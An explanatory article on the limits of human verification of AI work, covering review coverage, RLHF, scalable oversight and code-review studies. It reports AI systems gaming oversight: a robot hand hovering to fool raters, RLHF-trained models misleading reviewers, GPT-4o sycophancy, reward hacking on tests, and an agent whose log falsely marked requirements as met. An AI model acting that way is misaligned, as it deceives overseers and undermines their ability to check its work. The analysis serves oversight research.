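# Why human verification does not scale: what people can and cannot check in the work of AI systems

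## What does it mean to verify an AI system's work?

Verification is any procedure that gives people grounds to accept a result. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the programs and the proofs, and their colleagues could check the work about as fast as it was produced. AI systems now write software, prove theorems and run experiments, and human checking no longer keeps pace. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. In principle, people can check such work by re-derivation, which means producing a result again by their own work in order to confirm it. Re-derivation takes more effort than any other kind of verification and is the first to become impractical as output grows, so it matters what the less laborious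 kinds can and cannot establish.

### Six ways to check a roster

Suppose an AI system has written a program that schedules 30 nurses on a hospital ward, four weeks at a time. The hospital's rules require a minimum number of nurses on every shift, eleven hours of rest between shifts, and no work during approved leave. The ward should also use as few expensive agency staff as possible. A reviewer, meaning anyone who examines the output before or after the hospital uses it, can check the work in several ways.

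The most laborious way to verify work is to redo it. The head nurse builds next month's roster by hand, or a second programmer writes another program from the same rules, then compares the result with the program's roster. Many different rosters can satisfy the same rules, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove an error. An experienced head nurse can, however, catch problems that easier checks miss. No written rule forbids leaving two newly qualified nurses alone at night, but the head nurse would never do it and would notice if the program did. The second programmer, who has only the written rules, would repeat the omission. Redoing work also requires materials that are often missing. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out research. Of the 24 runnable systems, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds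 or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

Reading every step takes less effort, since the reader doesn't have to invent anything. A programmer who goes through the code line by line might find that it counts rest hours separately within each week, so it fails to apply the eleven-hour rule between a late Sunday shift and an early Monday one. Readers easily miss things the code leaves out. For example, a night shift lasts an hour longer when the clocks go back, and code that ignores this still looks correct.

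Some results come with a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm the result with less work than it took to produce. Say the roster uses two agency shifts, and the program's output includes the claim that no roster could use fewer. Nobody could search through all the alternatives by hand. But if the output also shows that the night of the 24th requires three nurses with intensive-care training and that only one is available after approved leave, anyone can see within a minute that two agency shifts are unavoidable. This confirms the claim for this month's roster, but not for next month's, and it doesn't check any rule that the claim left out.

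Testing means running the program on chosen inputs, such as a quiet month, a month with a flu outbreak, or a month in which everyone wants the same weekend off, and checking the output. It can miss errors that appear only on inputs nobody tries. If each of 30 nurses may request any combination of days off in a 28-day schedule, there are more than 10^252 possible patterns of requests. Human testers tend to try only a few easy ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students judging whether programs were correct wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark that supplied the problems has about 34 per problem.

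With forty wards using the same program, the hospital may settle for an audit, in which someone examines a few rosters in detail and draws a conclusion about all of them. The auditor finds a fault only if they pick the roster that contains it and notice it there. Coverage is the share of outputs that a reviewer examines, and the detection rate is the probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty output notices the fault. If a fault affects one roster in a hundred, a random sample of ten will usually contain no faulty roster.

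Trusting the track record takes the least effort. The rosters worked last year, so the manager stops checking new ones. This fails when something changes, such as the staff contract or the version of the program. The manager also counts every fault that nobody noticed last year as a success.

The effort a check takes is a poor guide to its strength. Ding and colleagues rank checks by how strong a signal they give, with formal verifiers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. They put human judgement in the bottom group, along with the opinion of another AI model. On their ranking, a careful person reading every line is one of the weaker checks, despite being one of the more laborious. The example of the head nurse is a reason not to take the ranking too literally, because a formal verifier would have passed the roster with two novices on the night shift.

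### Judgement in training and judgement in use

People judge AI output at two points. During training, their ratings shape what the system learns to produce. Once the system is in use, they accept or reject its output, as the ward manager does with a roster.

The standard method goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train software on tasks for which nobody could write down a score, including tasks that people can recognise when they see them but cannot demonstrate. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict those choices. It assigns each clip a total reward R, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

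exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal predicted rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of one unit raises that chance to 73% for the clip with the higher reward. The robot then learned by trial and error to increase its predicted reward, which is called reinforcement learning, while people kept comparing new clips. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's companion post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons. A person made them in less than an hour, while the software went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. With language models, raters compare written answers, and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

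The reward model scores the other 99% of the behaviour in the person's place, and it reproduces the person's mistakes. The same OpenAI post describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping it. The researchers noticed and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. If they hadn't, the training would have kept rewarding the hand for hovering.

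When a person misses a mistake while using an AI system, the program is no worse than before. If the manager approves a bad roster, the ward is short-staffed one night and somebody complains. Such mistakes can still be grave. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent with access to a bank account or a clinical workflow can turn one wrong output into an action that is hard to reverse. It also lists approval fatigue and automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion) among the problems of systems that ask a person for permission. In these cases the damage comes from particular outputs, whereas an unnoticed error in training becomes part of the model and recurs whenever the model meets a similar case. Training can also make the error larger.

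In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when that enlargement happens. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They proved that, in an idealised version of the training, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement goes together with high reward among the answers the model would have given without that training. In an invented example, a model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its answers. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reward model learns exactly this preference, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β, where β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. The model then agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 5. The effect is very small if the model hardly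 ever agreed to begin with. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and these rewards shifted behaviour in every configuration tried.

Errors in training can also make the later check less reliable. Wen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human evaluations. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved 6 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. These percentages may not carry over to current systems, because the model was small even for 2024 and the reviewers had little time. But the mechanism does not obviously depend on the model's size or the time limit, since the training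 rewarded whatever convinced the raters, including better arguments for wrong answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Judgement failed again before release, when OpenAI chose to launch the update because automated evaluations looked good and trial users liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

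Developers also train models on automatic rewards, such as those for passing software tests or satisfying a proof checker. Human judgement then enters earlier, when someone writes the specification, which states what a result must satisfy. If a model finds a way to pass the tests without doing the task, training rewards the cheating. Qi, Wright and colleagues, in work from Anthropic in August 2026, name such rewarded cheating as a plausible cause of misbehaviour that appeared later.

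### Volume, difficulty and missing criteria

Reviewers can fail because there is too much to check, because they don't understand the work, or because nobody has settled what would count as correct. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, yet discussions of AI oversight often fail to distinguish them.

The simplest obstacle to verification is volume. Any competent nurse can check one roster, but a nurse with patients doesn't have time to check the forty that a hospital produces each month. More hours or more nurses would solve that problem. Adding people helps less when the work is difficult. If a program relies on an optimisation technique that the reviewing programmer has never studied, a second programmer with the same training adds little. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) happens to include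 a task of each kind. To test difficulty, it had people answer specialist exam questions without the relevant training. To test volume, it gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. An ordinary educated reader could manage the story questions given the full half hour, but similar extra time would not be enough for most people to answer the exam questions.

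The line between work that reviewers lack the time to check and work that they cannot understand is not perfectly sharp, since a reviewer with enough months could learn an unfamiliar technique. It still holds for practical purposes. Bodkin and colleagues argue that researchers worried for years about AI output that experts could not understand, but that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm oversight long before that point. Their evidence comes from software and AI research, and includes reports from researchers at AI companies that they barely look at code any more. In parts of mathematics, AI output could well exceed what experts can understand before there is too much of it to check.

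Neither time nor expertise helps when there is no agreed criterion for good work. A head nurse and a union representative may both understand a roster completely and still disagree about whether it is a good one, because they disagree about whether nurses with small children should get Christmas off every year. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from training data, in which one user prefers a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. Averaging over many raters reduces noise in the ratings, such as that caused by fatigue, but it cannot settle a disagreement of principle.

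*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found such a disagreement among three certified psychiatrists who used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality they were rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the ratings followed from coherent but incompatible views of good practice, with one prioritizing safety, for example, and another keeping the patient engaged. With only three psychiatrists, the result may not hold for the profession, but it does show that training and shared instructions don't guarantee a common standard. An average of the three scores would represent a view that none of them holds.

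### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Research on these obstacles is called scalable oversight. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) first defined the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the example of a hypothetical office-cleaning robot. Ideally, training would reward the robot for work that a user would approve of after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on those by sweeping the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues define the problem as how to get safe behaviour when the designer has a sound way of evaluating the work but lacks the resources to use it often, a constraint they call a "limited oversight budget".

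Six years later Bowman and colleagues defined the term as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task calls for. Under this definition, supervisors are short of competence rather than time. The office user of 2016 could always get the right answer by taking an afternoon to check under the rug. A supervisor whom the system outperforms may take just as long and still get the wrong answer, particularly if, as Bowman and colleagues allow, the system is acting to mislead. A method can therefore succeed by one definition and fail by the other. Training a reward model on a small number of careful human evaluations saves human time, but if those evaluations are wrong, the model carries their errors over to cases that no person evaluated.

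The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since drifted further. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper, uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, a definition that includes no people. A broader definition, which covers both original senses, is methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully evaluate unaided. Even this definition assumes that a correct evaluation exists. The user with a free afternoon could tell whether the office was clean, and Bowman and colleagues planned their experiments around experts who could mark the answers at the end. But when three psychiatrists disagree about a reply to a suicidal patient, there may be no correct evaluation to find.

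Most of the methods that later researchers proposed address the second definition, which concerns superior systems. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI company using one of these methods in production, and they know of no literature on extending human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output.

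## Why can people not redo what AI systems produce?

The case against relying on re-derivation comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Redoing a piece of work takes a person about as long as doing it would have taken in the first place.
2. AI systems produce far more work each week than the people who could check it are able to do in that time.
3. The output of AI systems is growing faster than those people's working hours.

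Conclusion: people can redo only a small share of what AI systems produce, and the share is shrinking.

The argument doesn't rule out redoing a single result that matters enough, and it leaves open whether anyone needs to redo the rest. Redoing work can also take less time if a person follows the AI system's route and skips the dead ends, but this is closer to reading the work than to redoing it, and the person may repeat its mistakes. Redoing the work independently can take too long to be practical. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI system Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years for it, and nobody is going to spend that long confirming the fixes. Anthropic could see that the errors had nearly stopped,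 which is a good test of whether the fixes reduced those errors but doesn't show that they broke nothing else.

### The volume of AI output

According to Osmani (2026) in *Agentic Code Review*, code review used to keep pace with code because a senior engineer happened to read code faster than a junior one could write it. AI agents now write a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

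As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic, which published these figures in June, warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI-written code can be wordy. In a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks for which they could use AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough middle value of 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. But reviewers still have to read the extra lines, so the eightfold figure is the relevant one for their workload.

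Other companies report smaller increases of the same kind. In one year at Meta, lines per change rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%, or about three times as much code per developer (Houck 2026, *What are code reviews even for?*). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the staff did. If the researchers dropped everything else and worked as fast as the agents, they could redo a little under a third of the agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of research and development at Anthropic in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while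 a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the output.

Mathematics is the plainest case, because referees normally examine papers one at a time. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them for errors less than 24 hours later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). The model worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). If a referee needed only 20 hours per manuscript, which is a guess and probably a low one, the whole set would take one person more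 than 14,000 hours, or over seven years of full-time work. The three withdrawals can't be used to estimate an error rate, since nobody knows how many of the manuscripts anyone had read by then. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, so people have a smaller and different job with those.

### How many errors get through

Suppose that a team receives N outputs a week from AI systems, and that a share e of them are faulty. Its reviewers have H hours a week between them and spend a hours on each check, and their detection rate is d. Their coverage is then

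c = min(1, H / (aN)),

and if they pick outputs at random, the expected number of faulty outputs that get past them each week is

N · e · (1 − c·d).

Suppose a team has 200 reviewer hours a week, and each check takes one hour and has a 60% chance of detecting a faulty output. If the team receives 200 outputs a week, 2% of them faulty, it can check them all. On average, it catches 2.4 of the 4 faulty outputs and passes 1.6. If output rises to 1,000 a week and nothing else changes, the team can check only a fifth of it and passes an average of 17.6 faulty outputs. A fivefold increase in output therefore produces an elevenfold increase in missed errors. The table shows variations on the busier week.

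| Situation | Coverage | Faults caught per week | Faults passed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs | 100% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 outputs | 20% | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 outputs, reviewers notice every fault | 20% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 outputs, five times the reviewer hours | 100% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 outputs, re-derivation at five hours each, detection rate 0.9 | 4% | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 outputs, error rate 0.18% | 20% | 0.2 | 1.6 |

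The team catches 2.4 faults a week both before and after the increase, so its records would not show that anything had gone wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), whose model of overloaded review has nearly the same form, makes the related point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume.

Re-derivation is the most reliable way to check a single output, but it lets through the most errors of any method in the table. When reviewers don't have enough hours to check every output, the number of faults they find per hour matters more than the reliability of each check. A five-hour check would have to be five times as likely to find a fault as a one-hour check to find as many faults per hour, which is impossible if the one-hour check already finds 60% of them. Better reviewers don't help much, because most of the faults are in outputs they never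 open.

The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that AI systems are getting better. If the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.18%, the team is back to passing 1.6 faulty outputs a week, even with four fifths of the work unread. But the review then contributes very little, since 1.8 would get through if nobody checked anything. The team would also have trouble telling that the error rate had fallen this far. Its reviewers would find a fault once every four or five weeks, and reviewers who had stopped paying attention would also report few faults.

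It is hard to say whether errors are falling fast enough. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, so the failure rate fell to about a third of its earlier level. According to Kwa, the code merged per person roughly tripled over about the same period. If the rate of faults in merged code had fallen by the same proportion as the failure rate, the total number of faults would have stayed about the same, but more would have got through because review coverage had dropped. This comparison is crude because another copy of Claude judged the successes, and failures that make an engineer step in differ from the faults that slip past a reviewer.

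Naito answers the objection similarly, arguing that failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Naito is counting the absolute number of failures, which seems right for the fields he or she has in mind, such as patent examination and court filings, where one bad decision can do lasting harm. For less serious work, the share of outputs that are faulty may matter more. In the example, that share rises only from 0.8% to 1.76%, and it could not exceed 2% even without review.

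Hiring more reviewers postpones the shortage. Naito proves that if the reviewing load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however large the starting margin. At 30% growth, doubling a fixed capacity delays the shortage by ln 2 / ln 1.3 years, or about 2.6. That rate now looks modest beside the growth of GitHub, the platform on which much of the world's software is built. It handled about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026, according to Anthropic. Many commits are never reviewed, but if a reviewing load grew fourteenfold in a year, doubling capacity would delay the shortage by about three months.

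Reviewers could keep up indefinitely if their capacity also grew by a large enough percentage every year, for example because AI tools made each of them steadily faster. There is little sign of that so far. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. This doesn't prove that the tools are useless, because the people with the longest queues may be the ones who use them most. A company can also tell its own engineers to submit less, which a patent office can't do with its applicants.

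### Review as the part that does not speed up

So far the reviewers have let the surplus through unread. A company can instead hold everything back until somebody has reviewed it, and then review limits how fast the company can work. Engineers know this limit from computing as Amdahl's law. If review makes up a share r of the work and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

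times faster. Take a job of ten hours, eight for writing a program and two for reviewing it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the job takes three hours, which is 3.3 times faster, and review now fills two thirds of the time. If the writing takes no time at all, the two hours of review remain. With review at 20% of the work, the gain is therefore at most fivefold, however good the AI system becomes.

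Anthropic's merged code has increased eightfold. Its developers could review every line as carefully as before, in the same working hours, only if review originally took an eighth of their time or less. That is possible, since Houck cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, and at 7% the amount of code could grow about fourteenfold before review filled all their working hours. But Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now reads every proposed change before it is merged. It seems likely that people there give each line less attention than they used to. Developers elsewhere often report the same bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% named review capacity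 as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

Kwa applies similar reasoning to research as a whole. If half of a researcher's job is something other than coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. The amount rose eightfold, so the other work cannot have kept pace. Using less rigid assumptions, Kwa estimates that Anthropic's researchers get roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times as much done as before, though some colleagues at METR dispute this. According to a summary by Globaia, METR later examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The gap between eight times the code and twice the progress could have many causes besides review, including code that was barely worth writing.

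Amdahl's law caps the gain only for organisations that keep reviewing as they did before. A company can get the full benefit of writing code faster by reviewing less of it, but then the errors in the table start getting past review.

### A reviewer who could have done the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, criticize human review for reasons that don't depend on volume. They write about policing in the United Kingdom, where official guidance commonly relies on an officer to check an AI system's output. They think this made sense for older tools built for one task. For example, a program that scores the risk of reoffending has a known error rate, and the officer is expected to add context that the program lacks, not to check the calculation.

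A general-purpose system that summarises a case file does the officer's own analytical work. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently, and either way the summary saves no work. Relins and Birks therefore argue that a police force can't have both the time saved and the safety of human judgement. For example, a witness in a 60-page file might give two different times for the same event, while the summary mentions only one. Every sentence in the summary could be true, and the officer would find the omission only by reading the file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. The officer can't rely on the system's explanation of its answer either, because experiments that Relins and Birks cite found that a language model's stated reasons often differ from what determined its answer.

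The dilemma describes the officer's problem well, but it proves less than Relins and Birks want, because an officer who could write a summary might be able to check one without redoing it. If writing it would take three hours and comparing a finished one with the file took one, the force would still save two. The dilemma applies fully only where checking takes about as long as doing the work. Summaries come fairly close to that, because most of the labour lies in reading the source, but many other tasks are much quicker to check. Anyone could confirm the two agency shifts in the hospital roster in a minute. Even with summaries, the force could redo one in twenty and use the rest on the strength of that sample. The officers would know less about each summary than if they had redone them all, but this is a difference of degree, and Relins and Birks make the stronger claim that combining automation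 with oversight is incoherent. They recommend a pause on using general-purpose AI in police operations until someone has worked out how to evaluate it there, and that recommendation doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

### Trust in other people's work

People accepted most of science without redoing it long before AI systems existed. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this practice in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). If Alice has good reasons to believe that Bob has good reasons for a claim, then she has good reasons to believe the claim, even if she could not produce or understand Bob's evidence. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment that none of them had the time or expertise to carry out alone. Either each author can know the result without having all the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Hardwig concluded that deferring to experts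 is often more rational than thinking for oneself.

Friedman, the mathematician who wrote about OpenAI's manuscripts, holds a stricter view. He believes results that a computer has checked, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a reasonable ideal for a mathematician working in his own field, but as a general standard it would mean that none of the 99 physicists knew their own paper's result was true. Hardwig has answered the complaint about AI if it is only that people take its results on trust.

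Alice needs grounds for trusting Bob, and the usual grounds are weaker when Bob is a machine. In the physics collaboration, someone knew the reasons for each part of the result and could defend it under questioning. AI output may have no such person behind it. Murphy-Hill lists a lack of "author stewardship" among the causes of the extra burden on reviewers, so the colleague who submits the code may not be vouching for it the way a human author once did. But someone who has steered a task usually knows something about how the result came about, and OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

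Human authors also put their careers at risk. A physicist who publishes a careless measurement may find it harder to get the next job, while a model has no career to protect. The company behind the model does have a reputation, and OpenAI withdrew the faulty manuscripts within a day. But one company is responsible for 722 papers from one system, listed simply as the work of "OpenAI", which Friedman calls highly unusual. If the system is prone to a particular mistake, that mistake could appear in dozens of the papers, whereas mathematicians with different training are less likely to all make it.

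AI systems are in one respect easier to trust than physicists, because researchers can give a model thousands of problems with known answers and measure how often it is right. Nobody has ever tested a physicist that way. A measured error rate is arguably a better reason for trust than a doctorate, provided that the new work resembles the test problems and the company hasn't replaced the model since the test. Neither condition is secure, because research problems are new by definition and some companies release several models a year. Convincing output is no substitute for a measured error rate, since Wen and colleagues found that training models on human approval made people accept more wrong answers. By Hardwig's argument, then, people can rely on AI systems whose work they can't redo, but only if somebody has established that the systems are reliable. If people's only reason to trust a system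 comes from reading its output, that reason weakens as they read less of it.

### Whether volume comes before difficulty

Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers before difficulty does. If so, coverage should fall sharply while the detection rate is still respectable. Their data from AI developers' public software projects fit this prediction quite well. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's output of code grew by 183%. Meanwhile, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Multiplying these figures implies about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, which is what we would expect if reviewers spread a fairly constant amount of attention over nearly three times as much code.

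The same figures could have another explanation. Reviewers also comment less on code they don't follow, and Bodkin and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers could have understood the code with more time. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of the engineers and managers were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones, which could reflect hurry, difficulty or both. More time would plausibly be enough for ordinary software, since any competent programmer can follow much of it in an afternoon. It is less likely to be enough for mathematics. A single result can be too long for anyone to read, as the first version of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in November 2026, and even a shorter version might be beyond most mathematicians.

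Volume and difficulty are also hard to treat as successive stages, because the first can lead to the second. Bodkin and colleagues themselves cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library ended up worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Engineers who stop reading code because there is too much of it may lose the skill they would need to check it later. More reviewing time would have been enough at the start, but after losing that skill they would also have to relearn how the system works.

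## How much do human reviewers catch?

The imaginary team in the coverage calculation noticed 60% of the faulty outputs it examined. That rate is hard to measure for real reviewers because researchers have to know which outputs were faulty, and companies have no such list. Studies of companies therefore count things that leave a record, such as whether anyone looked at a change, how much they wrote about it, and whether someone later undid it. Detection rates come from experiments in which researchers know the right answers in advance.

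### Code review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues counted reviews in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents left any trace in these projects, with the nine months up to June 2026. A merged change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The share of changes reviewed stayed near 80% for those with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes.

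Reviewers opened most changes about as often as before, but they commented much less. In early 2024 they left about 4 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they left 1.4 on changes that involved AI and 1.8 on other changes.

The steady 80% also leaves out the busiest accounts. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 "fleet operators", accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes tripled to 15%. When the groups are combined using the monthly tables, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%. Newer projects account for some of that decline, because people still reviewed about 40% of the fleet accounts' changes in projects that were active throughout.

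The review rate is a weak measure of coverage, since one click on "approve" counts as a review. The comment rate is a better measure of attention, but it probably exaggerates the decline. The line counts include machine-generated files and copied libraries, which nobody would comment on, and AI-written code tends to be wordy. Reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved. The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is especially unreliable, because some popular tools leave no trace, so the "other" group must contain a good deal of AI-written code. Above all, the comment rate doesn't measure how many faults reviewers catch, since a reviewer can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and write nothing.

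### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also covers what happened after review. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes merged per engineer. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The total volume tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%.

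| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume of changes also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

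Yet reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, usually because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of all changes at the company. If human reviewers had been catching many faults of this kind, and nothing had taken their place, the share should have risen. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those faults instead, the AI-written code contained fewer of them, or human reviewers had never caught many. *Code reviews do not find bugs*, a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, argues something like this last explanation. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, in which participation in code review predicted how many defects turned up after release. The data from He and colleagues don't show which of these explanations is right.

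Reverts are also a poor measure of the faults that matter most here. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, so reverts miss any fault that nobody notices. Developers may also fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers did not follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes any more often than with new features, which is mildly reassuring. The company doubled its output per person without an obvious disaster, but it now knows less about its own code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their figures would not show slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, which seems right.

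### Experiments with known errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested people on work whose faults the researchers knew. The work came from Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists each step it takes. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

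In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and checked the results. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right answer.

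The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a right answer when the agent made its mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

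For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the standard one, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so their detection rate was 54% both times. The small gain came from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the standard display and none with the new one.

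The new display did make people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in those answers was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. This may be partly because the display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's log listed as met, even where the log was mistaken. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but a display that makes people more confident without raising the detection rate is harmful when they get an answer wrong.

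The 54% figure depends on the conditions of the study. Participants were checking unfamiliar web searches with a soft limit of five minutes, and an accountant with an afternoon to check a balance sheet would presumably do better. Other conditions made the task easier. Participants knew their job was to find mistakes, half of the answers contained one, and they could repeat the search themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

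### Automation bias and loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of an industrial operator's job can make the remaining part harder. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, checking those decisions is an impossible task for a person.

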